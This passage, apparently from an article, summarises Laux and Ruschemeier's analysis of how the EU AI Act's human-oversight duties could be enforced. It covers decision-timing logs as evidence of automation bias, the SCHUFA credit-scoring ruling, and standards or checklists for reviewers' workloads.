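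Enforcement faces the same difficulty, because one wrong decision seldom proves that a person relied too much on a machine, and re-creating the conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of an overseer's decisions. Article 26 will require organisations to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If these logs record when each case appeared and when the reviewer decided it, an expert could see, for example, that someone had approved 50 complex files in ten minutes. Experienced reviewers can also decide quickly, so such records would be more convincing alongside a test with planted errors.

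The test in European data-protection law already goes beyond whether a trained person had the power to intervene. In the *SCHUFA* case, about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making an automated decision under data-protection law. A duty on attention could similarly depend on what overseers do with the system's output instead of what they have learned about the system.

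Detailed requirements may belong in the technical standards that will accompany the Act, because a rule that suits hiring could be useless for medical devices. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for this bias could be the best measure. They doubt that lawmakers will demand such a costly test for every high-risk system. They also suggest a cheaper alternative, a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. The checklist could at least make an organisation record how many cases each reviewer handles and when they rest.
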